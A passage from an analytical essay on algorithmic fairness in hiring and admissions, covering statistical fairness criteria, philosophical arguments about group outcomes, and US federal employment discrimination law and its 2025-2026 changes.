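Compared with a single cut-off, 31 people from B replace 31 from A. Those who lose their places average 1.38 in quality, and those who gain them average 1.12. This lowers the average quality of all 137 hires by only 0.06 standard deviations. The loss is smaller when the scores are less accurate. If they have a validity of 0.4 and satisfy Cleary's rule, expected performance falls by about 0.02.

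The small average loss does not show how individuals are affected. The company rejects 93 people from A who score between 0.99 and 1.49, and each of them scored higher than someone it hired from B. Only 31 of the 93 would have been hired under a single cut-off. An employer that cares only about total output may consider the average loss trivial, but someone who thinks each applicant is owed an accurate comparison with the others will object however small it is.

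The loss also depends on B's lower scores being accurate. If the groups are equal and the scores understate everyone in B by half a standard deviation, the same two cut-offs select the best 137 people. Average quality then rises from 1.87 to 1.93, and the 93 people from A have no grounds to complain that the selection is inaccurate. The company needs evidence about performance to tell whether separate cut-offs lower or raise the quality of the people it selects.

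Separate cut-offs also avoid the guessing about group membership that Zhang and colleagues found in constrained models. Everyone in B gets the same advantage, including people whose files look typical of A. Hiding group membership from a model can therefore sacrifice more accuracy for group balance and harm some of the people the balancing was meant to help. But United States employers have legal reasons to hide group membership, and Rottman and colleagues advise them not to adjust scores by group at all.

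A company can also equalise the groups only on its shortlist and leave the final choice to managers. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models this and finds that the result depends on how closely the screening algorithm agrees with the managers. If the algorithm learned from their past ratings, the extra women it adds to the shortlist will mostly be those the managers would also rate lowest, and few will get offers. Given two equally accurate algorithms, choosing the one that agrees less with the managers improves both diversity and the expected quality of hires, because the two stages then use different information.

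### Removing race from an admissions model

In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) estimated what happens when a university stops using race to rank applicants. They used 59,833 applications submitted over four years to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained models on three years of admissions decisions and used them to rank the 15,540 applicants from the fourth. The top fifth formed a pool for admissions officers to review first.

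| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities' share of the top pool | 53% | 20% |
| Average test percentile in the top pool | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Share of the top pool actually admitted or put on the waiting list | 47% | 49% |
| Applicants consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Applicants sometimes in and sometimes out | 31% | 42% |

The rise in test scores is about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. As in the example with two cut-offs, a large change in group balance had little effect on the average score. But it affected many individuals, since about 1,000 of the roughly 3,100 places in the pool moved from minority applicants to others.

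The evidence on merit is weaker than the title suggests. The models predicted the university's past decisions, which had taken race into account, and the study did not measure how students later performed. The test averages leave out everyone who did not submit a score. Percentiles have little room to rise above 97, so they may hide differences among very strong applicants. Still, removing race changed the pool far more than it changed these measures of academic strength.

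The last two rows come from retraining each model 1,000 times on slightly different samples of the same data. Even with race included, only 9% of applicants were almost always selected for a pool that holds 20% of them, so more than half of the places depended partly on chance. Removing race increased that share. When a policy change replaces some applicants with others, not everyone in either group can claim to have earned a place by a stable measure of merit.

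### Asking one model for both kinds of fairness

Some computer scientists try to build group and individual fairness into the same model. A February 2026 review of these efforts by Benítez-Peña and colleagues summarises 16 works, including Binns's article. The most common approach gives the model two penalties, one for gaps between groups and one for scoring similar people differently, and lets the developer set the weight of each.

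The review also explains why no such method can fully achieve both aims by adjusting finished scores. If the groups' scores differ and the company wants equal selection rates, the adjustment has to depend on group membership, so two people with the same original score must sometimes get different results. Loosening both requirements reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Some researchers dispute that the conflict is inevitable. They argue that it can come from biased data and may disappear when a model treats similar people alike and also matches the truth about them. In the example with 137 places, this would help if the scores understated B's quality, but not if the difference in quality were real.

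There is little evidence on how these methods perform in hiring. Most of the studies use the same few data sets on income, reoffending and credit, and none of the data sets listed in the review records hiring decisions. Nearly all the methods assume that the developer knows every person's group during training. Only 56% come with public code, and only one study systematically compares fairness, accuracy and computing cost. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also found little guidance on how to set the weights. An employer that adopts such a method still has to decide how much accuracy or equal treatment to give up for a smaller gap.

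## Whether unequal group outcomes are unfair in themselves

An employer that gives up some accuracy to shrink a gap between groups needs a reason to think the gap matters. The gap may be evidence of faulty scoring, such as a biased target or poor measurement of one group. Or justice may require a smaller gap even when the scoring is faultless. Suppose an insurance company selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, then finds that the gap arises because the job needs a licence that fewer of the women hold. This would reassure someone who cares about the gap only as evidence of biased scoring, but not someone who thinks justice requires similar results, because the gap is as large as before.

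### A fair predictor that violates ten criteria

The best-known argument against treating group criteria as requirements uses coins. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a pile of coins with different chances of landing heads, each with a label that correctly states its chance. Everyone gets a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads each person's label, reports it as a score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The argument has three premises:

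1. If fairness requires a criterion, a perfectly fair predictor can't violate it.
2. The coin reader is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is the right thing to use and has nothing to do with the room, and no other method would predict better.
3. The coin reader can violate ten of the eleven group criteria that researchers have proposed.

Fairness therefore does not require any of the ten criteria. To support the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as expected, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

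| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right (precision) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
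| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The proofs by Kleinberg and Chouldechova depend on unequal base rates, so they can't explain this result. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to even and therefore harder to predict.

Calibration within groups is the eleventh criterion, and the coin reader can't violate it, because a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance in either room. Hedden concludes that calibration may be a real requirement of fairness. His argument therefore only partly supports people who reject group criteria, since an employer also has to compare groups to check calibration. Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but each coin had a 10% chance of heads in room A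 and a 30% chance in room B, only a score based on the room would be calibrated. In such a case, Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the score depend on the group.

The conclusion covers predictions, not what people do with them. Hedden compares a fair predictor to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour. If the charge hurts poor drivers, a government can keep it and cut their income tax. Similarly, a society could leave a fair predictor alone and address inequality through reparations, taxes or separate cut-offs for different groups. If those remedies are politically impossible, there may still be good reason to change the predictor, even though its predictions are fair.

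### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin reader is the wrong kind of predictor to draw general conclusions from. Someone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but an employer can't hire the same applicant a thousand times and so has to use data about other people. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record or from the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's conduct conflicts with the right to be treated as an individual, so it needs a justification. A large social benefit may not be enough unless the harm from mistakes is also in proportion between groups, which a criterion such as equalised odds might ensure.

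They conclude only that an example about coins gives no reason to dismiss equalised odds for predictions based on other people's data, and every AI hiring score is such a prediction. They don't claim to have shown that fairness requires equalised odds.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers that the example is easy to repair. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same chance of heads, and each label comes from tosses of other coins in the batch. The predictor now relies on data about other coins, yet it seems just as fair. Hedden had also extended the argument to people. If borrowers are sent to two rooms at random, any calibrated algorithm that predicts who will repay a loan can still violate the ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. These answers seem right, so the source of the data can't be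 what matters.

Two other differences between coins and people matter more. One is that people aren't assigned a sex or race at random after everything else about them is settled. If the 40 people in the example were split at random between two rooms of 20, room A would get the same 20 people, 12 with high coins and eight with low ones, about once in 138 billion tries. A large gap between women and men is therefore a sign that sex is connected with something that affects the scores, although the connection may be innocent.

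The other difference is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about its chances, while an applicant's score depends on how much the evaluator has found out. The earlier case of speech recognition software that is less accurate for one group's accent resembles room B, because a calibrated model would give most of that group scores near the average. But better software would fix this, whereas the coin example assumes that no better predictor exists. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that an employer's scores are unfair, but they give the employer a reason to ask why one group is harder to predict.

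### Whether calibration is enough

Calibration can also hold when a scorer is plainly unfair. Suppose 70% of applicants from the east of a city and 50% from the west would do well in a job, whether they belong to group A or group B. Four-fifths of A live in the east and four-fifths of B in the west. A dishonest employer scores people only by address, giving 0.9 to the east and 0.1 to the west. Applicants with the same score are equally likely to do well whichever group they belong to, so this scorer meets a weak form of calibration that many researchers use, which doesn't require the score to equal the true rate.

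Cases like this led Eva to propose base rate tracking. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued in 2022 that weak calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. In the example, 66% of A and 54% of B would do well, a difference of 12 percentage points, but their average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, a difference of 48 points. The scorer fails base rate tracking because the gap in scores is four times the gap in outcomes.

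But if the employer changed the scores to 0.7 and 0.5, it would pass base rate tracking while still judging everyone by address. If it hires from the top of a ranking, it would also hire the same people as before. Base rate tracking can therefore reveal exaggeration in the scores, but an employer needs other evidence to find out whether the scores ignore individual applicants' abilities.

Nor does base rate tracking avoid the conflict with equalised odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, write f for the average score of unqualified people and g for the average amount by which qualified people's scores fall short of 1. If p is a group's base rate, then

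average score − base rate = f − p(f + g)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in both groups. Equalised odds, in the form that applies to scores, requires f and g to be the same. Both criteria can hold only if p(f + g) is also the same, so either the base rates are equal or f + g is zero, meaning the scorer makes no errors. Stewart and colleagues prove that comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't remove the conflict.

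People also disagree about whether fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* sets out three claims that can't all be true: uncalibrated scores aren't unfairly biased in job markets, they are unfairly biased in sentencing, and the two settings don't differ in this respect. The first claim fits the earlier case of two applicants with the same test score. Their calibrated estimates differed because their groups had different averages, but many people think an employer should treat them alike, which means accepting uncalibrated scores. The chapter concludes that people should make their views about algorithms consistent with their views about ordinary hiring, but it is more tentative about which claim to give up.

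### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration helps an employer decide what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness concerns how to treat them. To assess fairness, Hellman looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives, using an invented exam as an example.

| | 100 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|
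| Well prepared | 66 | 38 |
| Share of A grades that went to prepared students | 75% | 76% |
| Share of C grades that went to unprepared students | 70% | 72% |
| Prepared students who got a C | 9% | 58% |
| Unprepared students who got an A | 59% | 8% |

A grade means about the same for women as for men. But a prepared man is more likely to get a C than an A, while an unprepared woman is more likely to get an A than a C. Hellman compares this with airport searches and criminal trials. Airports search many innocent people to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. An evaluator that made the airports' trade-off for one race and the courts' trade-off for another would be judging the two races by different rules.

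Hellman accepts that the exam figures don't prove the examiner used different rules for women and men. More of the women were well prepared, so an imperfect test will give women more A grades, both deserved and undeserved. To prove different rules, someone would have to compare women and men about whom the examiner had equally strong evidence. Hellman therefore treats an unequal balance of errors as a reason to investigate, especially when a group has suffered discrimination.

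An investigation might show that the data are biased, as when arrest records reflect where police patrol, or that they are accurate but record the effects of an earlier wrong. Suppose Black applicants left school early because their schools were bad, and people who left early do worse in a job. An employer that rejects these applicants may be predicting correctly, but it uses one injustice as the reason for a further disadvantage, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

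Hellman also doubts that anyone has a right to the most accurate test available. If an exam fails to distinguish well-prepared students from weaker ones, well-prepared women and men have the same complaint, and it isn't about unfair treatment compared with the other sex. Supporters of individualised evaluation sometimes assume instead that every applicant is owed the best possible judgement. On Hellman's view, an employer that gave everyone a cheap, rough test might overlook talented applicants without wronging anyone.

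### When a statistic is good evidence

Fleisher proposes treating all group criteria as evidence of whether a system is fair. Researchers use a criterion to check finished systems, which assumes that every fair system meets it, and to constrain training, which assumes that every system that meets it is fair. The first assumption fails if a city recommends lead removal for every house because a poisoned child is far worse than some wasted work. If Black homeowners more often have lead paint, the recommendations violate calibration and base rate tracking, but nobody has grounds for complaint. The second fails because, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out, a model can meet statistical parity while picking one group's members almost at random.

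Evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Fingerprints on a weapon can help identify a murderer even though murderers sometimes wear gloves and innocent people sometimes touch weapons. On this account, an employer should first decide which moral reasons apply and establish what it knows about its applicants, then work out what results a fair evaluator would produce, and only then look at the actual results. If an insurance company has good reason to think its male and female applicants are equally able, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 is strong evidence of a problem. But if 60% of the men and 40% of the women hold a licence that the job requires, a fair evaluator should produce a ratio of 0.67, and a ratio of 1 would need explaining.

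Equalising a statistic between groups doesn't necessarily fix the problem behind the gap. Fleisher points out that COMPAS could equalise false positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores, which would help no Black defendant. An employer whose software garbles some women's interview answers could add points to every woman's score until the selection rates matched, but the women whose answers were garbled would still rank too low compared with other women. A constraint on training makes more sense when the training data caused the bias and the constraint corrects it. *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of a talk by the computer scientist Sharad Goel, also warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

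Fleisher gives a convincing account of how to use a group statistic once someone has a view of what fairness is, but doesn't supply that view. In one example, a school aims cash assistance at Black students to redress past wrongs. As a result, Black students who turn out not to need the money or benefit from it are more likely to receive it than other students who don't. Fleisher assumes that such a policy can be fair and that the unequal error rate is therefore harmless. Someone who thinks affirmative action is unfair would draw the opposite conclusion from the same error rates.

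### Integration

Some philosophers hold that group outcomes matter because of their effects on society, whether or not the scores are accurate. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) that racial segregation in the United States is a main cause of racial inequality. It cuts Black Americans off from the contacts through which people hear about jobs, and it lets stereotypes persist because people seldom meet anyone who contradicts them. It also produces officials and managers who know little about many of the people they serve. Anderson supports affirmative action as a way to end this segregation, and she sees the people it selects as helping to integrate an institution rather than as recipients of compensation.

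In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Marilyn Zhang applies a similar idea to tools that predict whether defendants are dangerous. On this view, justice is about whether people can relate to one another as equals, and in an unjust society that can require adjusting the tools' scores.

However, if an employer picks women carelessly to fill half its places, more of them will struggle, and their colleagues may end up with stronger stereotypes than before. Anderson's argument is a reason to avoid this, because integration works only if people meet as competent colleagues. The earlier example with 137 places showed that careful selection can change group balance a lot while making the people selected only slightly weaker on average. But the newly selected people from group B were weaker on average than those they replaced, and colleagues who knew this might not regard them as equals.

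The argument also does not support equal selection rates in particular. A team with 40% women may be as well integrated as one with 50%, and a company whose claims handlers all work alone at home may gain little from either proportion.

### Bottlenecks in opportunity

In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin starts from how a society structures its opportunities. A bottleneck is something, such as a degree required for most good jobs, that people must get through to reach many of the things they value. Fishkin builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society that stops reserving the rank of warrior for rich families and opens it to anyone who passes a test of strength. Rich families still supply nearly all the warriors, because only their children eat well. The test may be perfectly accurate, but some children never had a chance to become strong, and the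 society offers hardly any other route to a good life.

Fishkin wants societies to help people through bottlenecks and to open ways around them. This supports looking at group results, because a requirement that shuts out most of one group may also be blocking many people outside it. If an employer drops a needless degree requirement because of its effect on Black applicants, white applicants without degrees benefit too. Here too, the group gap is evidence, but of a fault in the range of opportunities rather than in the scorer.

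Critics can reply that the remedy belongs earlier in life. The obvious way to help the hungry children is to feed them, and an insurance company doesn't improve any school by hiring a weaker claims handler. Fishkin answers that there is no age at which everyone could be given a fair start. People learn much of what they know at work, and parents' jobs affect their children's chances. Better nurseries would also come too late to help anyone who is applying now.

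How well this answers the critics depends on the job. A claims handler may catch up in a few months of training, so a company could reasonably select for potential. A hospital can't make up for ten missing years of surgical training after hiring someone.

### Compensation

A third argument is that selectors owe something to groups whose members have suffered injustice. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring on these grounds in *Preferential Hiring* (1973). One objection is that this disadvantages applicants who did no wrong. Thomson accepted that few of the young white men who lose out have personally wronged anyone, but replied that they have profited from wrongs their community did, for instance by facing less competition.

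Even if that is true of white men in general, the policy places the whole burden on a few applicants near the cut-off, while the successful executives who gained most from past discrimination keep their jobs. A tax would spread the burden more fairly, which is one reason to prefer the kind of outside remedy that Hedden suggests. Defenders of the policy can answer that money is a poor substitute for the positions a group was excluded from.

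The benefits may also fail to reach the people whom injustice harmed most. Alan Goldman objected in the 1970s that an employer picks the best-qualified members of the favoured group, who are often the ones injustice harmed least. A surgeon's daughter from an excellent school gains a place, while people whose schools failed them are never shortlisted. The difficulty is greater because a benefit to one member of a group doesn't make up for a wrong to another. As Hellman argues in another context, an exam that is unfair to well-prepared men does not become fair just because other men, who never sat it, face less competition for jobs.

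The duty not to compound injustice avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require an employer to repay a debt, and it applies only to applicants whose own records were harmed by an earlier wrong, so the surgeon's daughter would gain nothing from it. Because it applies person by person, it gives an employer a reason to examine individual histories, but no reason to equalise selection rates. Supporters of compensation who want equal rates must also argue, for example, that the wrong was done to the group as a whole, or that no employer can trace its effects on each person.

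### If the scores were perfect

If a smaller share of people were qualified in group B than in group A, a perfect AI evaluator would violate statistical parity but satisfy the other ten criteria that Hedden considers, as well as base rate tracking. Hedden thinks a perfect algorithm would not be unfair just because base rates differ. Viganò and colleagues' concern about how the harm from mistakes is distributed would also disappear, although they could still object to judging a person from other people's data.

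On Hellman's view, perfect scores would remove the warning sign but leave one of the dangers. The company would have no errors to compare, so differences in error rates could not prompt it to ask why fewer people in B are qualified. If the reason is bad schools, selecting on perfect scores would compound that injustice more reliably than selecting on poor scores. Fleisher could still treat the difference in selection rates as evidence, but only about the society the applicants grew up in.

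Perfectly accurate scores would barely weaken Anderson's argument, since an accurately chosen workforce can be just as segregated as a badly chosen one. They could also make bottlenecks worse. If every insurer wanted the same qualities and measured them perfectly, a person without those qualities could no longer get hired at any of them by luck, and would have to look for other kinds of work or employers with different ideas of merit. The case for compensation would also remain, because a score that predicts performance perfectly doesn't show who has suffered an injustice or who has benefited from one.

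Better evidence could settle some of the remaining disputes. Researchers can study whether bad schooling caused the gap, whether working together weakens stereotypes, and how quickly people with poor preparation catch up. If the extra hires succeed, people who opposed separate cut-offs only because they expected those hires to fail should change their minds. Supporters whose only aim is integration should likewise abandon separate cut-offs where the policy makes colleagues more hostile.

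But two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree. In the example with 137 places, both could accept that unjust schooling caused the difference between the groups, and that separate cut-offs would replace 31 people from A with 31 slightly weaker people from B and make the workplace better integrated. One might hold that an employer may not turn away a better applicant, who did nothing wrong, to repair damage that others did. The other might hold that nobody's claim to a job is strong enough to outweigh that repair.

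## United States federal employment law

Federal law limits how employers in the United States can settle this disagreement. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination, restricts what an employer may do to an individual because of race or sex. It also restricts neutral requirements that exclude more of one group than another. The executive branch has been trying since 2025 to remove most of this second restriction, but only Congress or the courts can do that.

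### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is called disparate treatment, and it requires intent but not ill will. An insurance company that turned down a woman for a job because women leave their jobs sooner on average would break the law even if it had no hostility toward women.

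An applicant can win a disparate impact case without proving intent to discriminate, by showing that a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, sets out the three steps of such a case. The last column of the table applies them to an AI model that takes off points for career gaps.

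| Step | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The penalty for career gaps lowers women's selection rate |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | People with career gaps handle claims less well |
| 3 | Applicant | The employer refuses an alternative that works as well with less impact | A model without the penalty predicts performance equally well |

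Congress wrote these steps into the statute in 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had let employers meet the second step just by producing some evidence of a business reason. Congress reversed that part of the ruling, so an employer now has to persuade the court. Congress kept the rule that applicants must identify the practice that caused the gap, unless the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a model with thousands of predictors.

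An applicant who proves disparate impact can get back pay and a court order to change the practice. Only an applicant who proves intentional discrimination may also get damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages.

Title VII sets no minimum size for the gap in the first step. The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted for their own enforcement. Courts may use it, ignore it or rely on tests of statistical significance instead. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices described it as no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". An employer can therefore lose with a ratio above 0.8 or win with a lower one.

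The Office of Legal Counsel holds that disparate impact law protects men and white applicants as much as anyone else, although some legal scholars have argued otherwise. If the office is right, men could challenge the AI interview scores that Avery and colleagues studied, which would have shortlisted men at 0.64 times the rate of women.

### Protection for individuals and for groups

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) created disparate impact liability. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that lack of intent did not excuse requirements unrelated to the work. Even so, Title VII does not require employers to prefer anyone to correct a statistical imbalance.

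In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Court held that even a true generalisation about women did not justify treating an individual woman according to it. The department had made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the average, but many women die younger than the average man, and they had taken home less pay without getting a longer pension in return.

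*Manhart* therefore rules out what economists call statistical discrimination. An employer that moved each woman's test score part of the way towards the women's average would break the law, even if this made its estimates more accurate. Generalisations from other facts, such as a career gap or a nursing degree, are lawful unless the employer uses them as a cover for sex discrimination or they fail the three steps of a disparate impact case.

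*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a state agency that used a written test to decide who was eligible for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates passed much less often than white candidates, but the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
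| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the balanced final result was no defence, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black employees did not give these four that opportunity. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that the four had used a group statistic to prove their case, so the majority was inconsistent in ignoring the group's final result. The majority's position makes sense if a group statistic is evidence of a faulty test. The promotion of eleven Black employees doesn't show that the test measured anything useful, and a capable person who failed it still lost the chance of a better job.

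If an AI screen unjustifiably rejects many women, the employer can't excuse it by favouring women at the interview. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies usually don't examine each stage if the final offers are balanced, but that policy limits only the cases the agencies bring, so a woman rejected by the screen can still sue.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also made it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. To balance results, public employment offices had been reporting scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group, so a Black and a white applicant with the same answers received different scores. Under the Act, the company with 137 places could not lawfully set one cut-off for women and another for men. The ban makes no exception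 for adjustments that improve accuracy. An employer that found a test underpredicted Black employees' performance could replace or redesign the test, but it couldn't add points to Black applicants' scores.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of its fire department's promotion exams because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates had passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court held that the city had discriminated against them. To discard results because of race, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates is not enough, because the employer also needs strong evidence that it refused an equally good alternative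 or that the exam was not job-related.

The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven's candidates had already studied for months and taken the exam. This suggests that an employer using AI for selection faces less legal risk if it compares groups while developing a model than if it changes the model after seeing who made the shortlist.

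*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, so it doesn't directly govern private employers. The Court ended the use of race as a factor in admissions but allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life, if the account shows a personal quality such as courage or determination. A model that scored essays could lawfully give credit for such experience, but it could not infer the applicant's race from the essay and raise the score for that reason. Fryer's proposal to let race affect how a model interprets SAT scores would probably be unlawful too, although its purpose is accuracy.

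Employers must therefore make decisions about individuals largely without regard to race or sex, even when group information would make those decisions more accurate. This matches the version of the individualist claim that concerns how decisions are made. But under *Griggs*, applicants can still use group results to test whether a neutral practice is justified, and the current federal dispute is mainly about that use.

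### The federal government's case against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible. It also directed them to reconsider pending cases and court settlements that rely on the doctrine, and to explore whether federal law can override similar state protections (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. This took no rights directly from private applicants, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that only agencies could enforce such regulations.

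The Court itself then narrowed a similar rule in voting law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), non-Black voters challenged a congressional map with a second majority-Black district. Louisiana had drawn the district after lower courts found that a map with only one such district probably diluted Black votes. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that voters could win by showing a discriminatory result without proving discriminatory intent. The Court nevertheless held that the statute imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the majority had turned a test of effects into a test of purpose.

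The Office of Legal Counsel applied this reasoning to hiring in June 2026. Its argument starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers that fear lawsuits over unequal results will start choosing people by race to avoid them, as New Haven did. The office concludes that disparate impact liability, as the EEOC has applied it, is unconstitutional. To save the statute, it interprets disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, and makes three corrections:

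1. An employer has to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diploma requirements are presumed to be job-related.
2. An applicant has to show, from the first complaint onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap, and not some outside factor or another part of the hiring process.
3. An applicant has to prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking its cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's choice stands.

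The second correction is closest to existing law, since Congress left that part of *Wards Cove* alone and the Court repeated it in a 2015 housing case. The first is much harder to reconcile with the law, because the office now presumes that requirements like those in *Griggs* are lawful. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a good reason to think the company discriminated intentionally, but the Court decided the case on the assumption that it had not.

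The office's standard is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress declared that it was restoring the meaning of "business necessity" from *Griggs* and other rulings before *Wards Cove*. *Wards Cove* had required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way", and Congress considered that too weak. The office's standard is weaker still, because the office would accept a practice that is merely convenient or helpful.

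The office is right that disparate impact law can push employers towards deciding by race, and *Ricci* is a clear example. But employers also have a race-neutral defense, which is to show that their selection procedure works. The office objects that this is too expensive. By its count, the 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance. That complaint is reasonable from a small firm but weaker from a large AI vendor with thousands of performance ratings from past hires, which should want to run the study anyway.

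The first correction gives anyone who defends AI selection for its accuracy a reason to worry, because a model that misjudged thousands of people could survive a legal challenge as long as its mistakes seemed sensible. Under the traditional standard, an employer whose model shuts out many women has to show that the model's penalty for career gaps helps identify good claims handlers. Under the office's standard, the employer could point out that long absences could plausibly weaken someone's skills.

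### What binds a court

An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can still sue if the agency declines to act. The judge applies the statute and the Supreme Court's rulings, not the administration's policy.

| Source of law or policy | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, including the 1991 changes | Courts, agencies and employers with at least 15 workers | In force |
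| *Griggs*, *Manhart*, *Teal* and *Ricci* | All lower courts | Not overruled |
| *Callais* | Lower courts, in voting cases | Could influence later rulings on employment |
| Executive Order 14281 | Federal agencies | In force |
| Office of Legal Counsel opinion | Executive agencies, not courts | Issued on 9 June 2026 |
| 1978 guidelines | Employers, for record-keeping; courts need not follow their interpretation of Title VII | Proposed rescission went to the White House for review |
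| EEO-1 workforce report | Companies with at least 100 employees, and some smaller federal contractors | The EEOC has proposed to abolish it |

Banks and colleagues stress that the opinion cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 Act, and that *Callais* does not by its terms change Title VII. *Callais* could still be influential. Five weeks after deciding it, the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in another voting case, the first time a majority had used the phrase approvingly. If employers challenge disparate impact law, the justices could strike it down or reinterpret it as a test of intent, as they did with the Voting Rights Act. Justice Scalia predicted a confrontation over disparate impact law in *Ricci*, but the Court has so far avoided it.

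The guidelines were close to repeal by October 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House, a step that comes before publication. Repeal would remove the four-fifths rule as a federal enforcement standard, but courts could still compare selection rates and applicants could still rely on the difference. Employers would have less guidance about how much evidence of validity is enough.

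The EEOC voted two to one on 21 July 2026 to approve the proposal to abolish the EEO-1 report and allowed 30 days for public comment. Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, said collecting demographic data might promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said ending the collection would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The EEOC has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and to inform some investigations.

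Lucas is concerned about what employers might do with the data. An employer that sets a target for each group may well end up choosing people by race, but comparing prediction errors to check whether a model is as accurate for women as for men involves no decision about anyone because of sex. The Office of Legal Counsel does not address this difference when it complains that the guidelines inject race into the evaluation of nearly all employment practices.

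In October 2026, the EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The 2012 document had set out best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Agan and Starr's experiment gives some reason to let employers see criminal records, since hiding them widened the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants. But it doesn't show that a record predicts how well someone will do a particular job.

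### Accurate scores and the limits of the law

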